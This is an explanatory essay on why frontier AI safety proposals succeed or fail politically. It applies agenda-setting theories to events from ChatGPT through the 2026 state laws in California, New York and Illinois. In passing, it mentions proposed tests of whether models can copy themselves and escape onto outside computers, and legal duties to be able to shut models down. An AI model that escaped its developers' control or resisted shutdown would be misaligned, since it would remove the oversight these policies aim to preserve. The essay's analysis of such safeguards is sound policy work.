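# The Political Feasibility of Frontier AI Safety Policy and How Policy Windows Open and Close

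## Political feasibility and policy windows

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators in the United States and elsewhere have proposed many rules meant to keep such models safe, from a duty to publish a safety plan to a ban on more powerful systems. Most of these proposals have not become law. A proposal's political feasibility, which campaigners also call its tractability, is the chance that the people who must agree to it will adopt it, given what they want. Feasibility is separate from merit. A well-designed rule may have no chance this year and a fair chance next year, even if its text stays the same.

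Opinion polls alone are a poor guide to feasibility. They record which side people take, but feasibility also depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter who tells a pollster that she favours strict rules for AI but votes on grocery prices gives her senator little reason to spend time on AI. Even a popular and salient proposal has to get past veto points, the stages or offices at which someone can stop it. In the United States, a bill normally needs a committee's approval in each chamber, a majority in the House, 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. In Britain, one party usually controls both the legislature and the executive, so a determined government meets fewer obstacles.

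People often confuse the Overton window with a policy window. The Overton window is the range of policies that a politician can back without seeming extreme, and it usually moves slowly. It is named after Joseph Overton, an analyst at the Mackinac Center, an American think tank. A policy window is a limited period in which a stuck proposal has a real chance of adoption. A proposal can stay inside the Overton window for decades without ever getting a policy window.

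### Kingdon's three streams

The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who asked in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* why the US federal government takes up some ideas and ignores the rest. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) describes his model, in which three processes, which he called streams, run more or less independently and at different speeds. Kingdon rejected the textbook sequence in which officials notice a problem, civil servants work out the options and a minister or president picks the best.

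In the problem stream, officials come to focus on one problem out of the many they could worry about. A number may change suddenly. For example, a rise in unemployment from 6 to 10 percent is a crisis, even though 10 percent would not be news in a country where it is always that high. A report may also show that an existing programme has failed, or a focusing event, which is a sudden and visible occurrence, may draw public and official attention to a problem.

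In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest-group analysts circulate and revise proposals, often for years before anyone powerful takes an interest. Kingdon called this process "softening". The proposals that survive look workable, fit the values of specialists in the field, have a tolerable cost, and stand some chance of being accepted by the public and elected officials. Meanwhile, in the politics stream, elections replace office-holders, interest groups gain or lose strength, and the national mood shifts. By "mood", Kingdon meant the climate of opinion as politicians perceive it, which may differ considerably from poll results.

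Someone has to join the streams, and most windows close before anyone does. Kingdon called the person who joins them a policy entrepreneur. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, quote his definition of policy entrepreneurs as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". The entrepreneur keeps a proposal ready, waits for a problem it could solve, and presses it on officials while they are both attentive and willing.

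Policy solutions often exist before the problems they are used to address. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress built the PATRIOT Act largely from existing surveillance proposals. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm uses this example to urge AI safety advocates to draft their proposals before a crisis.

Kingdon's book was mostly about how issues reach the agenda, but many issues that reach it go no further. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé 2026) reviews later scholars' corrections to his framework. The most useful one for AI comes from Nicole Herweg and colleagues, who in 2015 divided the policy window into an agenda window and a decision window. During an agenda window, a problem and a proposal come together and officials take the matter up. During a decision window, supporters have to assemble the votes, and veto power and party numbers matter only at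 this stage. A crowded Senate hearing on AI is evidence that an agenda window is open, but almost no evidence that a decision window is.

Applied to AI, Kingdon's account implies that a law passed after a scare will closely resemble a proposal that existed before the scare, and that alarm without a worked-out proposal will lead to speeches rather than legislation. The account would be weaker if legislators wrote a major AI statute from scratch in the weeks after an incident, and weaker still if they passed one without any new problem, change in the national mood or turnover in office.

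### Why some disasters change the law

Kingdon wrote that a disaster can sweep aside everything else on the agenda. Thomas Birkland, who has studied disasters and policy since the 1990s, thought this was overstated, and replaced Kingdon's loose notion of a focusing event with a definition that researchers could measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, restates that definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, it does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm later, the harm falls on a definable place or community, and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time as the public. It is called "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

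In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The contrast between two American accidents is the most instructive part for AI. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. The damage was highly visible, and according to Birkland, the outrage broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation, leading to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had much less concrete political results. People could not see its effects, and the two sides of the nuclear debate were already entrenched.

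Organised groups also make a difference. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, and that groups then often worked to widen the issue or contain it. Containment can succeed, as with school shootings in the United States, which repeatedly capture attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that rival advocates flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem to crowd out others. Their review also cites research suggesting that a single event seldom opens a policy window, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates.

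An AI-assisted attack that shut down a city's hospitals would meet every part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. A model that behaves alarmingly in a laboratory test looks more like Three Mile Island, with nothing to photograph and no injured community. The steady growth of AI capabilities is hardly an event at all. DeLeo and colleagues make a similar point about COVID-19, which profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the press but was not sudden, surprising to experts, or confined to one place. They judged that it therefore worked differently from a classic focusing event, and that it had not yet led to robust learning for future outbreaks.

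Birkland's work suggests that legislators will act on AI incidents when the harm is visible and local and organised groups are ready to campaign on it. Legislative action on an incident without identifiable victims would be evidence against this. The AI incidents of 2026 partly test the prediction.

### How attention fades

A legislature needs months to pass anything, so it matters how long public alarm lasts. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that American public attention goes through a cycle that depends more on boredom than on real conditions. At first only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic series of events alarms the public, who also become euphorically confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. Gradually people realise what a solution would cost, and that part of the problem comes from arrangements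 that benefit many of them. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and by then a newer problem is competing for their attention. After that, interest in the old problem revives only occasionally.

Downs observed that offices and programmes founded during a surge of public attention almost always persist after the attention fades. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up for the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, was still running programmes after poverty had dropped out of the headlines.

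Downs based his idea on impressions, and Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by coding 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where they could compare before and after, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Government reorganisation was busiest during the peak of public concern or just after. This support for Downs is decent but not overwhelming, because the 66 percent is based on five policy areas. In housing, which peaked in the 1940s and is not among the five, the average rate per decade was about the same before and after.

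If AI follows this pattern, legislators will have a year or two to act after a scare, and a modest agency founded in that time may outlast the concern that led to it. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute is already one American example. It was created in response to the first wave of concern about AI and survived the change of president in 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though with a narrower mission.

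It is less clear that AI will follow this pattern. Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that do not hurt most people much, that result from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. AI has the second trait, since more than a billion people use it and some very large companies sell it. It clearly lacks the third, because new models arrive every few weeks and each gives journalists and the public a new reason to pay attention. If concern about AI keeps rising for several years, Downs's cycle is the wrong model for it.

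### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, studied politics over decades and found long periods of little change interrupted by occasional large shifts. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term borrowed from a theory of evolution. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, they point to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, which Congress created in one large step in 1965.

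They attribute long periods of stable policy to what they call a policy monopoly, in which a small set of people controls both how everyone understands an issue and which institutions may deal with it. The same committee hears the same experts each year and adjusts the same rules. The monopoly breaks when outsiders get the issue defined differently or take it to another forum, such as from a federal committee to a state legislature or a court. Signé describes this last tactic, "venue shopping", as a way for advocates to look for a policy window instead of waiting for one. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*, by True, Jones and Baumgartner, attributes most of the pattern in policy outputs to friction, the resistance that institutions put between public priorities and government decisions. Veto points hold back change while pressure for it builds, so when change finally gets through, it is large.

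Baumgartner and Jones's punctuated equilibrium theory suggests that frontier AI will see years of minor measures and then a major law, probably after the issue has drawn attention beyond specialists. A steady run of moderate laws, each a little stronger than the last, would be evidence against the theory. Baumgartner and Jones draw on decades of data, but ChatGPT is only four years old, so in late 2026 it is hard to tell whether AI policy is in a long equilibrium or just off to a slow start.

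### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the American political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or are spread over many. Where a few gain and everyone pays a little, as with many farm subsidies, the beneficiaries organise, the payers hardly notice, and the policy passes quietly. A safety rule for frontier AI does the opposite, because it lowers a risk that everybody shares while a handful of companies bear the cost. Those companies have strong reason to hire lobbyists and contest each clause, but hardly any members of the public will press legislators to support the rule.

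Wilson thought such rules could still pass. Congress passed a car safety law in 1966 and several environmental laws soon after. Wilson called the pattern "entrepreneurial politics" because it takes a skilled advocate, such as Ralph Nader on car safety, to speak for people who have not organised, usually with the help of a scandal. In AI, though, the companies may act as entrepreneurs too. Signé cites Khanal and colleagues, who describe the big technology firms as "super policy entrepreneurs" that push some problems forward over others, offer their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research.

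Some rules also burden companies much more than others. A developer that already publishes a safety plan loses little if a law requires one, and may even gain if the law binds a less careful rival. A rule that lets an official hold back a product for six months would burden it far more. Wilson's reasoning therefore implies that companies will oppose a rule more strongly the more it burdens them, and that the most burdensome rules will need a scandal to pass. His reasoning would be weakened if companies fought light rules as hard as burdensome ones, or if a strict law passed against a united industry in a year without a scandal.

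### The charge of hindsight

Critics have long complained that claims about policy windows can't be proved wrong, because an analyst can say a window was open if a law passes, and closed or unused if it fails. Cairney and Zahariadis, who are sympathetic to Kingdon, concede that windows are the most criticised part of his theory. They also report the policy scholar Paul Sabatier's objection that windows seem to appear like a *deus ex machina* in arguments made after the event. The framework's popularity has not solved this problem. One review counted 311 substantial applications of it from 2000 to 2014, but found that most works citing Kingdon do so only in passing.

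Cairney and Zahariadis propose describing windows by size and duration and testing explicit hypotheses about them. One hypothesis is that officials are more receptive when powerful interest groups put up little opposition. They also note that some windows open on a known schedule, such as those tied to elections and annual budgets.

The complaint is largely right about how people use the term, but an analyst can avoid the problem by identifying an opening by something other than the law that came out of it, such as a dated incident, a change of majority, or a bill that Congress must pass by a deadline. The analyst then has to count the openings that produced nothing. Writers on AI policy do not always do this, and tend to remember the successes or their own near misses. Birkland's insistence on *potential* focusing events guards against the same mistake. Wilson's approach is less prone to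 it, because anyone can estimate before the vote who will pay for a rule.

### What the early federal agenda on AI contained

*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) is one of the few studies to apply Kingdon's framework to AI systematically. It examines whether the US federal government treated AI as a traditional technology policy issue, focusing on growth, international rivalry and expert advice, or took a newer approach centred on social harm and public participation. Schiff coded, paragraph by paragraph, 63 of the 66 strategic AI documents that the government had collected on AI.gov for 2016 to 2020. The 63 documents contained about 2,300 pages and yielded more than 4,100 coded paragraphs.

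Ethics came up in 57 of the 63 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation dominated the discussion in 40 documents and ethics in 12. The gap was widest for focusing events, nearly 96 percent of which were traditional, such as technical advances, military competition and programs that beat people at games. Scandals over biased facial recognition, crashes of self-driving cars, and the well-known warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Four familiar remedies made up 53 percent of all the solutions: cooperation with industry, research and adoption, access to data, and training. Only 24 documents proposed any concrete form of public engagement. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of tasks, came up fewer than 63 times in total, too seldom for Schiff to include it among the problems analysed.

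Schiff uses Kingdon's policy stream to explain why officials took up some ethical issues and not others. Officials could take up privacy or bias because engineers seemed to have fixes for them, but in 2019 the Commerce Department doubted that the science was ready for wider ethical standards. Proposals for strict precautionary regulation probably went beyond what American policymakers would tolerate. Agencies also interpreted broad ethical goals in terms of their existing duties, so the road safety regulator considered vehicle safety but not inequality.

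The 96 percent figure has several limitations. Schiff counted technical milestones as focusing events, which Birkland's definition would mostly exclude, and was the only person to code the documents. The sample is nearly all from the executive branch and ends two years before ChatGPT. Still, the figure is good evidence that when the first real surge of attention came, the federal government had many ready proposals for promoting AI and very few for restraining it.

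A later study of Congress by Schiff, which Signé summarises, found that legislators' attention to AI followed public attention on social media, but only when people were discussing the economy. Public discussion of ethics had no such effect, even as legislators grew more interested in ethics. If that still holds, public worry about lost jobs will draw Congress's attention more easily than worry about dangerous models.

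### The kinds of proposal

A proposal's chances of adoption depend as much on what it demands as on when it arrives. The usual proposals for frontier AI can be ranked from those that leave every decision to the company to those that take the decision away from it. This ranking is approximate, since a strict audit law can constrain a company more than a lax licence.

- Transparency: the developer publishes its safety plan, and the government gets no power to block a model.
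- Incident reporting: the developer must tell an agency when something dangerous happens. Legislators often put this in the same law as transparency.
- Independent audits: an outside body checks whether the developer follows its plan or meets a standard.
- Shutdown duties: the developer must be able to switch a model off, and must do so in circumstances that the law defines.
- Licensing: the developer needs government approval before it releases a model, or even before it trains one.
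- Pacing: the government deliberately limits how fast AI capabilities grow, for example by capping the computing power that goes into training.
- Bans: the law forbids a class of system altogether, either for good or until some condition holds.

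## The first policy window, from ChatGPT to the Paris summit

One of the first proposals to get wide attention after ChatGPT's release was also one of the most burdensome. On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It also asked for a new regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, an auditing system and liability for harm. No leading lab paused, although more than 31,000 people have signed the letter, including Elon Musk, who began planning his own AI company at about the same time.

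Within four months of ChatGPT's release, 58 percent of American adults had heard of it, according to a Pew poll cited in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, remarked that they could not have held such a hearing a year earlier, according to the transcript in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Hendrix, 2023).

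Another Republican, John Kennedy, asked the witnesses what specific rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass tests before release, such as a test of whether they can copy themselves and escape onto outside computers, and to be audited by independent experts. Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, backed licensing and compared it to the licensing of nuclear power plants. IBM's Christina Montgomery was the main dissenter. She saw no need for a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

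So licensing, one of the stricter proposals, had the support of a conservative senator and the best-known AI company. That support committed them to little, though, because the senators had no licensing bill in front of them. When Mazie Hirono, a Democrat, said she could not imagine a scheme that would cover something so vast, Altman replied that the licence was meant for artificial general intelligence, not for what current models could do. He thought such systems might be a long way off, so he was endorsing a burden on products that no company had yet built. The exchange fits Schiff's finding that the federal government had few ready proposals for restraining AI.

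Two weeks later, Altman joined Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and many leading scientists in signing a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, and cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. The statement proposed no policy, which is probably one reason the heads of rival companies could all sign it.

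### What governments did while they were paying attention

President Biden's White House began with voluntary commitments, which needed no vote. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, to protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to report what their systems could and could not do. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) set no penalty for breaking these promises, but announced that an executive order was coming and that the administration would pursue bipartisan legislation. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge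 to government action". The administration later issued the executive order but did not secure the legislation.

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Its strongest provision for frontier AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence (Federal Register, 2023). Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The company had to describe its training plans and how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. The order required reports but gave officials no power to block a model, so it was much weaker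 than the licence that Altman and Graham had discussed in May.

Two days later, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Anton Leicht, a policy researcher and sharp critic of the safety movement's strategy, credits the summit partly to Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. He argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that these meetings worked because politicians in 2023 knew they were ignorant about AI and wanted experts to explain it. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed on a joint declaration at the summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It placed no binding duty on anyone,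 and its firmest commitment was to meet again in 2024.

The British government also launched an AI Safety Institute to test models and told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, would lead an international scientific report. The United States set up its own institute the same month. Meanwhile, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said the code built heavily on the commitments companies had made in July.

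The many measures taken in these eight months were all either voluntary or within the power of a president or prime minister acting alone. In Herweg and colleagues' terms, an agenda window was wide open, but no decision window followed in Congress. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, had partly predicted this at the May hearing, when he said the Senate's purpose was to slow things down.

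### The retreat

The retreat began in Europe in late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, although France had proposed covering such models about 18 months earlier. Kraus connects France's reversal to Mistral, a French AI company founded in 2023. One of its co-founders, the former digital affairs minister Cédric O, warned that the Act could kill the company. In 2024 SB 1047, a California frontier safety bill, failed. The international tone changed more slowly. The 2024 Seoul summit still centred on safety, and G7 documents that year discussed AI's risks alongside its benefits.

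Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the series, which the French hosts had renamed the AI Action Summit. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) praised Bletchley and Seoul in one paragraph and gave most of its space to access, jobs, energy and development. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries that signed, including China, along with the EU and the African Union. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

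Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. But he added that not all safety concerns "go out the window", as quoted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025). Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency less than two years earlier, was also in Paris. *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) reported that he told an interviewer Europeans could decide for themselves but "don't have to regulate more".

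After Paris, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or free speech. A few months later the US institute became CAISI and was given the new task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity in which, according to Kraus, the word "safety" does not appear. The main risks it mentions are strain on power grids and exclusion from the benefits of the technology. Safety remained a low priority. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force wrote that only four of the task force's thirty members focused on safety.

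### Testing the explanations against the dates

Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, attributes the retreat to changes of government, competing priorities and a growing sense of competition over AI. Others blame company lobbying, the lack of a disaster, or advocates who asked for too much. All of these probably contributed to some degree, but the order of events helps to separate their effects.

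The change of government in Washington clearly explains the end of the executive order, which a different winner in 2024 would very likely have kept. It also explains Vance's speech and perhaps part of the G7 statement, since Kraus suggests that other leaders were reluctant to provoke Trump. It cannot explain France's reversal, which came a year before the American election, or the failure of SB 1047 in California, which Democrats govern. It also cannot explain why Congress passed no frontier safety law in 2023 or 2024, when Democrats held the presidency and the Senate. When Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, it at first mostly kept Sunak's safety commitments. It visibly stepped back only after Trump took office.

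Rivalry with China explains the timing less well. The main shock was R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it set off record losses in the chipmaker Nvidia's shares a week after Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 safety order. Concern about China was also much older. At the 2023 hearing, Graham gave it as a reason to seek controls that would reach China too. Biden's last major AI order, published in the Federal Register (2025) three days before he left office, stressed that America must stay competitive and cited the 2023 order with approval. Fear of falling behind therefore coexisted with modest safety rules for more than a year. It gave opponents of regulation a strong argument in 2025, which DeepSeek strengthened, but it probably did not decide when the window closed.

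No AI disaster had struck by 2023, and none struck in the next two years. This helps explain why Congress never acted, but not why the retreat came when it did, since the absence of a disaster was constant throughout. Legislators had a popular product and a set of forecasts, but none of the visible, local harm that Birkland emphasises. Meanwhile, people were finding AI useful. Kraus cites Ipsos polls in which optimism about AI products rose between 2022 and 2024 by 10 percent in France and Germany and 4 percent in the United States. Warnings also became less persuasive when the danger did not arrive as soon as predicted. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht 2024) gives the example of AI-assisted bioweapons: some officials left briefings believing the threat was more urgent than it was, and advocates lost credibility when studies found that current models added little risk.

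Industry opposition was stronger when a proposal imposed a greater burden, much as Wilson's reasoning implies. Companies signed a one-sentence statement about extinction and a list of voluntary promises, and Altman supported licensing for future models. Companies resisted more strongly once draft laws contained enforceable duties, in Brussels in 2023 and in Sacramento in 2024. This pattern fits the timing of the legislation well, but it fits the executive order less well because the order's reporting duties covered much of the testing that the leading companies had already promised to do.

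The evidence that advocates overreached is mixed. The pause letter was ambitious, but the measure Trump revoked was one of the lighter ones. Its frontier provisions caused it less trouble than the provisions around them. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that Biden had used a defence law for testing rules in an order that also dealt with algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs. In April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with "Biden-era censorship". Republicans had come to hear "AI safety" as a name for left-wing social policy, partly because officials and international bodies used the phrase for misinformation and diversity as well as for dangerous models. Advocates of frontier rules had limited control over how others used it.

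Treating Congress and the White House separately fits the evidence best. The policy window barely opened in Congress, because without a disaster no coalition formed that could pass a binding law over company resistance. One did open at the White House in 2023, and the 2024 election closed it.

### What lasted

The reporting duties ended because they depended on one president's executive order. Declarations did not bind the governments that signed them, and some voluntary agreements expired. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, companies pledged in the AI Elections Accord to curb AI's risks to elections, but the accord expired at the end of that year without a replacement.

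The institutes survived in both countries, as Downs would have expected. Several national institutes kept testing models together, Britain and Canada signed an agreement between theirs, and the scientific report from Bletchley continued as the International AI Safety Report. Congress had not written the American institute into law, so Trump could have abolished it as easily as he revoked the order. He may have kept it because a body that tests models is useful to a government whatever its view of regulation.

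### Was the window too small?

Leicht published his assessment on December 3, 2024, after Trump's election but before the inauguration. He concluded that the window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". He argued that rules against future dangers are easy to attack because they impose paperwork now and don't noticeably improve anyone's life for years. They also leave behind an organised opposition. SB 1047's critics mostly kept fighting after its supporters made real concessions, and he expected them to return faster the next time. He thought advocates should have used the window to build, fund and legally protect the safety institutes, and held off on binding rules until the risks were more tangible.

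Leicht's short-term judgement was very good. He warned that the executive order was in peril, and it was revoked within seven weeks. He was also right that the institutes were the most durable achievement. But his claim that the window was "too small" is truer of some ambitions than others. No legislature came close to adopting a pause, and Congress never voted on licensing. Reporting rules and a testing institute, however, were adopted, and it took an election to remove the reporting rules. The federal government had done something close to what Leicht recommended by founding an institute and passing no binding law, but the institute still lost part of its mission.

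Leicht's longer-term claim was that the effort had damaged the prospects of later safety policy, and later events support this less well. After Paris he wrote that safety was "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not enough for Democrats to enact it when they won. Yet California passed a milder frontier law in 2025, a year after SB 1047 failed, and in June 2026 Trump signed an order on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked, although the new one stops short of licensing. So a Republican White House took up the subject within a year and a half, despite the partisan label. The damage may have been slight all along, or AI may have become alarming enough by 2026 to outweigh it. Leicht had allowed for something like the second possibility.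 He accepted that his case for patience would be less persuasive if the risks arrived in a sudden jump, because advocates might then get no warning and no later window.

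## Which safety laws the American states passed and rejected

State legislatures voted on frontier AI safety bills while Congress held hearings. California, New York and Illinois now have frontier safety laws. California's governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill, and a bill much like the successful ones died in Utah. These outcomes are better evidence of political feasibility than polls, because each bill had to get past people who could block it. Legislators also copied from one another's bills, so it is fairly easy to see what they gave up. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the strictest proposals failed and that modest ones became law when they matched what leading companies already did. That is mostly right, although Illinois and Utah both complicate it.

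### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of at least $100 million, and some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol and build in the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 they would have had to hire an outside auditor every year and, according to LegiPlex's summary, show the attorney general the unredacted report on request. The law firm Pillsbury put the maximum fine at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for later violations.

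California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), or SB 1047, would also have required firms that rented out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. The version that the state Senate Judiciary Committee heard in April would have created a state body to oversee frontier development as well. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

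The bill still passed easily. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, so about three-quarters of the legislators who voted supported it. Several of the largest AI developers fought it fiercely, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. It was the strictest American frontier AI bill to reach a governor.

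In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same limitation. It uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS notes that an earlier draft would have required the attorney general to propose rules for smaller developers if they came to pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that provision. The vetoed bill and SB 53 differed mainly in how much they required of companies, which is a likelier reason he vetoed one and signed the other than his stated concern about smaller models.

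### What the later laws left out

*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, covers the same three laws as CSIS and is more precise about revenue tests and penalties. The summary below draws on both.

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (2025) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; computing providers; auditors | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus auditors |
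| Safety plan | Written before training | Published, reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly | Published, reviewed yearly |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours according to the Future of Privacy Forum, 15 days according to CSIS |
| Outside audits | Required yearly | Optional; developer discloses any it used | Optional; developer discloses any it used | Required |
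| Shutdown ability | Required | None | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liability and penalties | Clearer liability for harm; fines of 10 to 30 percent of training compute cost | Fines up to $1 million per violation | Fines up to $3 million for repeat violations | Fines up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The shutdown duty disappeared first. None of the later bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains one. An early version of the RAISE Act still banned releasing a model that is too dangerous, but the text that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 had dropped both the ban and the bill's whistleblower protections.

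Outside audits were more contested. New York's proposed audit requirement met fierce opposition and was dropped. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. CSIS attributes these cuts mostly to industry opposition and a feeling that the rules were too prescriptive, though it does not trace each cut to a particular company. Companies had much less reason to object to the surviving provisions. Most leading developers already published some kind of safety plan, and a $1 million fine is less than a day's sales for a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

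Once SB 53 was final, it became the template for other states. New York's RAISE Act had used its own cost thresholds, including a special rule for small models trained on the outputs of large ones, which CSIS thinks was a reaction to DeepSeek. The final version replaced these with California's revenue test and definition of catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A pending Massachusetts bill also moved toward California's version. CSIS calls this a possible "lock-in effect". The three laws are weaker evidence than they look because New York was partly copying a compromise that California had already reached.

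The main exception is Illinois, where SB 315 made outside audits compulsory less than a year after two larger states had dropped them. CSIS does not explain why they passed there. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, before the Illinois vote, because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and that may have helped. Virginia's legislators began with a bill to license independent auditors but ended with one that orders a study of the idea.

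### What the expert report did

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised to seek expert advice, which led to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and prominent opponent of the bill, was one of the three leaders of the group that wrote the report. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, the group took feedback from more than 60 experts. The final report, published on June 17, 2025, warned that the opportunity to set up effective rules "may not remain open indefinitely", but it endorsed no particular bill and avoided the shutdown question.

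The report favoured disclosure. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* lists the report's main proposals: publishing safety practices and pre-release test results, reporting incidents to the government, protecting outside researchers who test models, and no longer relying on computing power alone to decide which models a law covers. SB 53 follows much of this. According to the Governor of California (2025), the law creates a channel for incident reports, protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties, and has a state department recommend updates every year.

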